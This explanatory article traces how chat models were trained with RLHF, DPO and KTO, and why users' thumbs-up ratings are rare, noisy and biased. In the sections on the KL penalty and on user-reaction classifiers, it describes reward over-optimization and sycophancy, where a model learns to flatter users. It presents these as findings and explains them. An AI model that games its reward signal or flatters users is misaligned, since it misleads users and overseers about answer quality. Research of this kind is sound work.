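# Reinforcement learning from human feedback before reasoning models: why user preferences were hard to feed back into deployed models

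## How chat models were trained before reasoning models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The developer collects human judgments of the model's answers, trains a second model to predict those judgments, and adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. From 2022 until late 2024, RLHF was the usual last stage of training a chat model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

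Most of the judgments used to train chat models came from people the developers paid, even though the products had many users with opinions. ChatGPT reached one million users in five days and 100 million in two months, according to Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, and OpenAI (2022) invited them from the start to flag bad answers through the interface. Yet Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, reports that professional workforces still generate the preference data for the most popular models. The explanation starts with the training process, because each stage uses a particular kind of data and users mostly supplied questions.

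### Pretraining

A chat model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. This stage, called pretraining, takes most of the computing power. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the best-known base model of the period, OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 percent of the training mix. A smaller and more selective web collection made up 22 percent, and books and Wikipedia made up the rest.

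This procedure doesn't distinguish a helpful reply from any other plausible continuation. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The model continues a pattern that such a request might be part of on a random web page.

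People who used GPT-3 learned to work around this by writing prompts that made the answer they wanted the likely continuation. Brown and colleagues typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into the prompt and left the last one unfinished. These examples change what the model produces next but not its weights. The same is true of anything a user types into a chat model today, including a complaint.

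### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training is all training after pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage version that OpenAI then reused for ChatGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The objective was still next-token prediction, but on much better text. That objective tracks what people want only loosely. The model began to overfit after one pass over the demonstrations, and further training made it worse at predicting unseen ones. The team trained for 16 passes anyway, because human raters judged that the answers kept improving.

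A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but not how much worse the alternatives are or which of two decent answers a reader would prefer. Demonstrations are also slow to write. As Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and the second stage of training relies on this difference.

### The reward model

In the second stage, a labeler ranks several of the model's answers to one prompt. The unit of data is the pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

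These comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The team built it from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, the one that would otherwise choose a token. The training data contain rankings and no scores, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for language models as follows:

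$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives separate times for soft and hard eggs, and the reward model scores it 2.0. Answer B advises boiling the egg until it is done and scores 1.0. Since $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, the implied probability that a labeler prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. A three-point gap would imply a probability of about 95 percent, and equal scores would imply 50 percent.

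Training runs this calculation in reverse. For each recorded comparison, with $y_w$ the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. If the labeler did choose A, the loss in the egg example is 0.31, and the scores barely move. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment pulls the two scores toward each other much harder. Over many thousands of comparisons the scores settle where the predicted preferences fit the recorded ones best.

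The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the preferences the scores predict nor the policy that is best under those scores. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores of 102 and 101 would describe the two egg answers equally well. This kind of training also needs two answers to the same prompt, whereas an ordinary chat produces one.

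In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would have. Two labelers who saw the same pair agreed 73 percent of the time. The reward models were 72 percent accurate for the labelers they had learned from and 70 percent accurate for other labelers. That is a respectable result, but labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs, which limited how accurate a reward model could be. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where labelers disagreed.

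### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The third stage uses the reward model as a stand-in for the labelers. The language model is called a policy, a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm then makes the tokens of that answer more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can shift the policy. In the InstructGPT setup, each episode consisted of one customer prompt, one answer and one reward. No human read the answer or sent a follow-up message, so nobody could notice when the reward model scored a poor answer highly.

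Left to itself, this process would seek out exactly such answers. The training objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the current policy's probability distribution is from that of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each answer, so an answer that has become eight times as likely as it was under the reference policy has its reward reduced by about $2.1\beta$.

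Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers the reward model learned from, which are the only ones the reward model scores accurately. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's team also worried about over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality people care about falls.

The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

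$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the fine-tuned model produced the two egg answers equally often, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ would favor A by 2.7 to 1, the same odds as among the labelers. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds would be 7.4 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 to 1. An answer that only 73 percent of labelers prefer can thus become the one that practically every user gets. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but move toward it, and they amplify any systematic quirk in the labelers' judgments as much as their good sense.

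Ouyang and colleagues found another side effect, which they called an alignment tax. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fully fix this. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates worked better and did not reduce labelers' preference for the model's answers.

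All this took far less computing power than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.) So computing power alone is a poor explanation for why user feedback was slow to reach the models.

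Reinforcement learning is nonetheless awkward to run, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without it. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward stands alone: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, that term cancels, because only differences count there. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

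$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The developer can minimize this directly on a file of comparisons, raising the probability of winners relative to losers, with extra weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and holding single-turn dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO simplifies only the steps after the comparisons are collected, so someone still has to produce them.

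### Who supplied the data

For InstructGPT, the published dataset sizes make it possible to separate the users' contribution from the labelers'. Ouyang and colleagues list these numbers of training prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
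| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

Customers wrote roughly a ninth of the prompts in the first stage, four fifths in the second and all of them in the third. They wrote none of the demonstrations and made none of the comparisons.

The share was low at the start because the kind of data users provide depends on the model they already have. OpenAI needed prompts phrased as instructions, but customers of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote any, since GPT-3 did not reliably follow them. So the labelers wrote the first batch themselves, partly from use cases people had described when applying for access. The count of labeler-written prompts is also somewhat inflated, because the team built several training examples out of one instruction. Once an early instruction-following model was available, customers began giving it instructions, which the team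 could collect.

OpenAI took customer prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where it repeatedly notified customers that their data might be used for training. It used no data from customers' production applications. It also used at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information.

The judgments came from about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. Those who passed received detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The team kept the group small because close communication is easier with a few people who do the work full-time. One advantage of labelers over users is that researchers can tell them to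 value accuracy over polish, check whether they do so, and change the instructions if the results look wrong, as this team did during the project.

Labelers had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, without seeing where the answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading could differ from the customer's intention. The contractors who did this labeling were also not a representative sample of users. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

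Anthropic had the same people ask the questions and judge the answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what counted as helpful. The workers didn't have to guess what the asker intended, but people paid to think of tasks may choose different ones from people with a problem to solve. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's hired trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. They also ranked alternative replies from their own conversations with the chatbot.

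The InstructGPT method worked well as measured by labelers' preferences. Labelers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time (give or take 3 points), and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully built prompt. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

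To check whether the contractors favored InstructGPT because it had been trained to their own taste, the team hired a second group who had produced no training data. This group favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. However, the second group came from the same vendors as the first, and all the votes behind these figures came from paid raters. The team did not measure how often the customers themselves would have agreed with the labelers.

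The users' prompts were still valuable because they showed what customers wanted the model to do. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to those models nearly four times out of five. The researchers attribute this partly to the academic datasets' focus on tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what customers asked for. About 57 percent was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

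### When the public used a base model, and when it did not

The phrase "deployed base model" fits GPT-3 but is misleading for nearly every later model. It is sometimes used in accounts of this history to describe a model that improved as people used it.

OpenAI did sell access to a base model. In June 2020 it opened a private beta of its API, which lets other companies' software call the model, and described it as a general "text in, text out" interface that returns text meant to match the pattern in a prompt (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the documentation for a later replacement, calls the original GPT-3 models base models and states that base models are not trained to follow instructions. By March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). From the start, OpenAI offered API customers the option of improving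 performance on their own tasks with human feedback from "users or labelers" (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI released GPT-3's instruction-following successor in two steps. In January 2021, it put a first version, trained only on demonstrations, into the API as a beta. The InstructGPT project used prompts that people had submitted to this model in the Playground. On 27 January 2022, about a year and a half after GPT-3 became available, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). According to a footnote in that announcement, the API models were trained on the same feedback data by a slightly different method, so the research results describe models similar but not identical to the ones customers used.

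The model underlying ChatGPT, from the GPT-3.5 series, finished training in early 2022. Before releasing the chatbot late that year, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on dialogues, trained reward models on human trainers' rankings and ran PPO, repeating the process several times. Competing chat models also went through post-training before their public release. Users of these products therefore rated finished models that paid labelers had already shaped.

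A rating did not change that model either. The weights of a deployed model stay fixed while people use it, so clicking a thumbs-down button adds an entry to a log, and the next user gets answers from the same weights. A user who corrects the model may well get a better reply in the same conversation, but the correction does not affect anyone else's. It helps because it becomes part of the text that the model continues, which is also why worked examples helped GPT-3.

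A user's rating had a lasting effect only if the company included it in a later training run and released the resulting model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such an "update" to ChatGPT. It takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on answers written by people or other models, and runs reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one candidate and evaluates that before launch. The update replaces the model's weights without changing the product's name or look. Lambert notes that some applications use the preferences they collect for training, while others use them only to evaluate models.

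### The end of the period

The period ended with two releases, OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their developers trained them largely with verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check, such as testing whether a final answer is correct. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) says the main focus of development was RLHF with PPO in 2022 and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2025, and that essentially every major developer followed R1 with a reasoning model of its own. According to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, most of the progress in capability during 2025 came from this kind of training, which used computing power originally meant for pretraining.

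Human preferences were still used in training after reasoning models arrived. In May 2025, OpenAI listed whether users like the answers among the considerations behind its reward signals, along with correctness and safety. The two periods therefore differ in emphasis. Until late 2024, a developer that wanted a better assistant from a given base model relied mainly on human judgments of the model's answers, and the supply of good judgments did much to determine how quickly assistants improved.

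## What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records

Users of a released chatbot also judged its answers, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. These clicks cost the developer almost nothing, but each one carried much less information than a paid labeler's comparison.

A labeler who compares two answers about boiling an egg sees the same question both times, so the choice must depend on the answers. The labeler also follows written instructions and judges every assigned item. Comparing answers also cancels out differences in temperament, since a labeler who is hard to please still prefers one of the two.

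A thumbs-down on "boil it until it is done" records only that one person disliked the answer, not why or what would have been better. The user may have wanted exact times or a recipe, or may have clicked by accident. Some interfaces ask for a reason. People who disliked a message from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022, could choose from a menu that included "off topic" and "nonsensical". But clicking was optional, so Meta heard only from people who chose to respond.

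Users have an advantage over labelers because they know why they asked the question. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down also judges the answer on its own merits. Lambert points out that the answer chosen in a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) compared users' feedback on BlenderBot 3's messages with crowdworkers' judgments. Three crowdworkers judged each message in a sample, and the majority decided whether it was good. They approved of 82.5 percent of the messages users had left unrated and 89.7 percent of those users had liked, so a liked message was only about seven percentage points more likely to be good than an unrated one. Complaints were more informative, since the crowdworkers approved of 53.2 percent of the messages users had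 called nonsensical and 38.4 percent of those users had called off topic.

### Training on single ratings

The Bradley–Terry loss compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, but a thumbs-up marks only a single liked answer. Taking the rejected answer from another conversation doesn't solve the problem. If a developer pairs a liked answer about eggs with a disliked answer about taxes, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels out. The training algorithm can then reduce the loss by raising the score of every answer about eggs, good or bad, so the reward model learns which topics go with satisfied users.

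One way round this is to give up on comparing and predict the click itself. The developer trains a classifier, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, on logged answers. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta developed the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give the loss as

$$-\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

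where $u(x,y)$ is the classifier's score for the answer, and $s$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. Say the classifier gives an answer a 2 percent chance of a thumbs-up. If the user clicks, the loss is 3.9 and the score moves up sharply. If the user does nothing, the loss is 0.02 and the score slips slightly. Over many answers of the same kind, the two pulls balance when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency of clicks.

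Such a classifier predicts users' reactions, but readers can easily mistake its output for a measure of quality. Most of the examples labeled zero in its training data are responses that received no feedback. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), a study of user feedback on a conversational assistant, found that most users who gave no feedback had a satisfying experience.

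*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Han, Chen and colleagues, tested how much accuracy is lost when feedback covers one answer instead of comparing two. Using Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness comparisons, they kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these single labels was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the intact pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This suggests that labels on single answers can be nearly as useful as comparisons. However, every label in the test came from a paid worker's comparison, and half of them were positive. The test left out the missing reactions and self-selection that make real clicks difficult to learn from. Han and colleagues also note that a reaction at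 the end of a long conversation may concern an earlier answer, or the conversation as a whole.

The other way around the problem is KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed for answers that each carry a single label, "desirable" or "undesirable". Like DPO, it adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

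KTO first measures how far training has changed the probability of an answer, $r_\theta(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It then compares this number with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model in general. The value of an example is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

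and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. Suppose the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, so $r_\theta = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, and $z_0$ is 0.39. With $\beta$ and both weights set to 1, the loss is 0.27 if the user liked the answer and 0.73 if the user disliked it. The reference point takes over the job of the missing second answer. If the policy raises the probability of liked answers crudely, by drifting everywhere at once, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

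Measuring $z_0$ exactly would require the policy to generate new answers at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little computation.

The curve $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so examples far from the reference point barely affect training. A thumbs-up on an answer that the policy strongly disfavors may be a misclick, so limiting its effect can help. But if the label is correct and the example is hard to learn, the policy may never learn it.

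In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. A 7-billion-weight model trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair in a standard preference dataset solved 50 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of mathematical reasoning tasks. The same model trained with DPO on the full pairs solved 40 percent. The two methods scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and programming. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) later found that neither KTO nor a simpler loss for single labels was better overall, and in some cases KTO took 60 percent longer to train.

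Likes and dislikes seldom come in equal numbers, so KTO lets the developer reweight them. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the desirable examples to count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the undesirable ones. For one model, they discarded 90 percent of the desirable examples, gave each remaining one a weight of about 13, and still outperformed DPO. Treating every silence as a dislike would make the data far more imbalanced. If users liked one answer in 1,000, each like would need a weight of roughly 1,000 to 1,500, so a few misclicks could seriously distort training.

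### How rarely people react

A rate of one reaction per 1,000 messages is realistic. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart, the "love" reaction, which users can attach by holding a finger on a message. Few companies publish such rates, but there are figures for two other systems. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gives early rates for the chatbot of that name, and Xu and colleagues give rates for its first three and a half months.

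| System | Reaction | Share of the model's messages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Love | About 0.1% | Han and colleagues |
| Google's internal coding assistant, 2025 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% | Nam and colleagues |
| BlenderBot 3, first users | Thumbs-up | 3.4% to 4.0%, depending on model size | *BlenderBot 3* |
| BlenderBot 3, August–November 2022 | Thumbs-up | 2.3% | Xu and colleagues |
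| BlenderBot 3, August–November 2022 | Thumbs-down | 2.2% | Xu and colleagues |

In a study at Google by Nam and colleagues, 372 programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, and only 2 percent of conversations contained a rating. The researchers attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a research demonstration, had less reason than working programmers to skip the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but only 31 percent ever used them.

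Some of the users with the most to complain about may not leave a thumbs-down. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little feedback, found that some participants stopped giving it once the system had got basic things wrong more than twice. Others abandoned the task after 15 to 20 minutes.

A low reaction rate matters less to a company with a very large audience. Han and colleagues trained their classifier on a million examples, 100,000 of which had love reactions. At one reaction per 1,000 messages, collecting 100,000 reactions takes about 100 million messages.

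### How many answers a test needs

Rare reactions also make it hard to tell whether a new model is better. The standard method is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do. If users react to a share $p_1$ of answers from one version and $p_2$ from the other, the number of answers needed from each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

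The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, so when the two versions don't differ, the test wrongly reports a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the test detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five.

Suppose the old version earns a love reaction on 0.1 percent of its answers and the new one earns 10 percent more, or 0.11 percent. The difference is one extra reaction per 10,000 answers, and by the formula, detecting it takes about 1.6 million answers from each version. Detecting a 28 percent improvement would take about 230,000 from each. If the starting rate were 2 percent, detecting a 10 percent improvement would take about 81,000.

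Far fewer paid comparisons are needed. About 780 are enough to detect, with the same significance and power, that labelers prefer the new version 55 percent of the time. A 55 percent preference and a 10 percent rise in reactions are different kinds of improvement, so these sample sizes don't show how many reactions one comparison is worth. But they help explain why a developer without a huge audience would rather pay labelers than wait for clicks.

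In an A/B test of about this size at Meta, Han and colleagues compared a baseline model with two versions trained to attract love reactions, using a million prompts for each. The milder version received 9.7 percent more love reactions than the baseline. If the two were really equal, a gap at least that large would occur 3.4 percent of the time (p = 0.034). The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from less than 1 percent to nearly 19 percent. By the formula above, a test of this size would detect a true 10 percent increase only about three times in five.

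Even that estimate is optimistic because it assumes every answer is independent. Meta randomized users, and a user who gives one love reaction is more likely to give another. The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's reactions. With ten answers per user and a correlation of 0.05, both invented for illustration, the requirement rises from 1.6 million to about 2.4 million. The p-value would rise from 0.034 to about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The more strongly optimized version earned 28 percent more love reactions, a result that would easily remain significant after the correction.

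### When the mix of requests changes

A company that tracks its overall approval rate instead of running an A/B test can mistake an improvement for a decline. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2 percent of answers in casual chats and 0.5 percent of coding answers, and each kind makes up half of the traffic. The company releases a model that raises both rates by a tenth, to 2.2 and 0.55 percent. At the same time, more programmers start using the product, and coding grows to 80 percent of traffic. The overall approval rate then falls from 1.25 to 0.88 percent, even though users approve of the new model's answers more often in both categories.

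| Model | Casual chats | Coding | Overall, 50/50 mix | Overall, 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.0% | 0.50% | 1.25% | 0.80% |
| New | 2.2% | 0.55% | 1.38% | 0.88% |

The company's approval rate falls from 1.25 to 0.88 percent, a drop of 30 percent, although the new model does better at both tasks. Random assignment solves this problem because users of both versions then send the same mix of requests. The company then compares 0.80 percent for the old model with 0.88 percent for the new one.

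The numbers are invented, but shifts of this kind happen. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. According to a passage from the study quoted in National Review, messages asking for information or advice are growing faster than requests to carry out a task, and users rate them higher. This change in the mix of messages could by itself have raised ChatGPT's average rating.

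Randomly dividing users between two models doesn't remove the same confusion from training data, because it persists within each group. The old model might write warmly in 80 percent of casual chats and 10 percent of coding answers, even though warmth has no effect on whether people click. If traffic were split evenly between casual chats and coding, users would still like 1.8 percent of the warm answers and only 0.8 percent of the others, because most warm answers occur in casual chats, which get more likes. A classifier sees the prompt as well as the answer, so in principle it can learn that the topic explains the gap. With few likes to learn from, it may attribute the gap to warmth instead, and reinforcement learning would then make coding answers warmer for no benefit.

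When Nie and colleagues selected conversations for training, they matched the mix to overall traffic or to chosen targets, and capped each AI character's share at 3 percent. This keeps a popular use from dominating the sample, but it can't separate an answer's style from the topics where that style is common. To separate them, a developer has to vary the answers to the same prompt.

Some products ask users for this kind of comparison. ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked which was better, and the image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for every prompt. According to Lambert, the makers of image generators use these selections for RLHF. The method suits pictures because people can choose one at a glance. Two long answers take effort to read, and the two that ChatGPT showed Lambert were nearly the same, which makes the choice noisy.

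### From a complaint to a better answer

With enough traffic and random assignment, a company can use ratings to rank two releases by how often users approve. Ratings also help it find failures. About half of the BlenderBot 3 messages that users had flagged were bad by the crowdworkers' standard, compared with 17.5 percent of the unrated messages. But judging by the rates and totals that Xu and colleagues report, the flags covered only about 6 percent of all bad messages, because users left so many messages unrated.

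A developer can't learn what the model should have written from thumbs-downs alone, however many there are, so Meta went back to paid annotators. Nie and colleagues describe sending them selected conversations from the live product. The annotators answered questions about a reply, ranked alternatives, or rewrote it. The team kept these rankings as the main source of reward and gave models of user reactions a secondary role. User reactions stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, while the team could control the quality and makeup of the rankings in detail.

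### Whose conversations a company may use

A company needs the right to use a conversation before sending it to annotators or training on it. For personal accounts, companies mostly assume they have that right unless the user objects. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, explains how to opt out of collection by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI.

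OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that users who have opted out of training can still send a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that the company may then train on the entire conversation despite the opt-out. The conversation may be more useful to the developer than the rating, because it contains the prompt and the failed answer that a labeler needs.

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms and asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by October 8 whether it could train on their new or resumed chats (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). If users agree, it keeps those chats for five years instead of 30 days. Wheeler describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users switched the setting on (*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*,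 2025).

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one of Claude's answers also lets Anthropic store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The company separates the feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but may make it harder to tell whether ten complaints came from one person or ten.

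Google's rules for Gemini are similar. As of November 2026, training is on by default for adults with personal accounts, and human reviewers read some of the chats, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). If a user turns the setting off, Google stops training on their new chats, except when they submit feedback.

Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial services. A developer that learns from user conversations therefore sees mostly personal use and much less business use.

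## Why users' ratings differ from the quality of answers

A thumbs-up rate measures how often users click, and they click for many reasons besides the quality of an answer. This biases the ratings. Collecting more ratings averages out chance errors but doesn't remove bias, and reinforcement learning amplifies that bias just as it amplifies quirks in labelers' judgments.

### Biases in models of user reactions

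Nie and colleagues found four biases in the classifiers they trained to predict how people would react to Meta's AI characters. They describe how each bias arises but not how large it is, so the conversations and rates below are invented.

A user asks a character to plan a birthday party. The character asks how old the children are, learns that they are six, and produces a plan with suitable games. The user gives the plan a thumbs-up. The character's question made the plan good, but it enters the training data as a reply without a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues call this delayed feedback. Users often left the early clarifying replies unrated and reacted to the final, concrete answer, so the classifiers scored wordy answers above clarifying questions.

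Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 0.2 percent of clarifying questions, 1.5 percent of plans written without asking a question, and 3 percent of plans written after asking one. Asking first doubles the plan's chance of a thumbs-up. But a system that scores one reply at a time compares the question's 0.2 percent with the immediate plan's 1.5 percent, so training on those scores teaches the model to guess what the user wants instead of asking. Meta's reinforcement learning optimized one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so it could not credit a question for the answer that followed.

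Ending bias comes from users' habit of clicking thumbs-up as they leave a conversation. Suppose someone practices for a job interview for twenty minutes, then writes "That's all, thanks!" The character replies, "You'll be wonderful. Good night!" and the user gives that message a thumbs-up because the interview questions were good. Conversations often end with thanks and good wishes, so a classifier learns to associate pleasantries and flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues liken the result to the sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues noticed the same habit among users of Meta AI, a general assistant, who often used a love reaction to close a conversation warmly.

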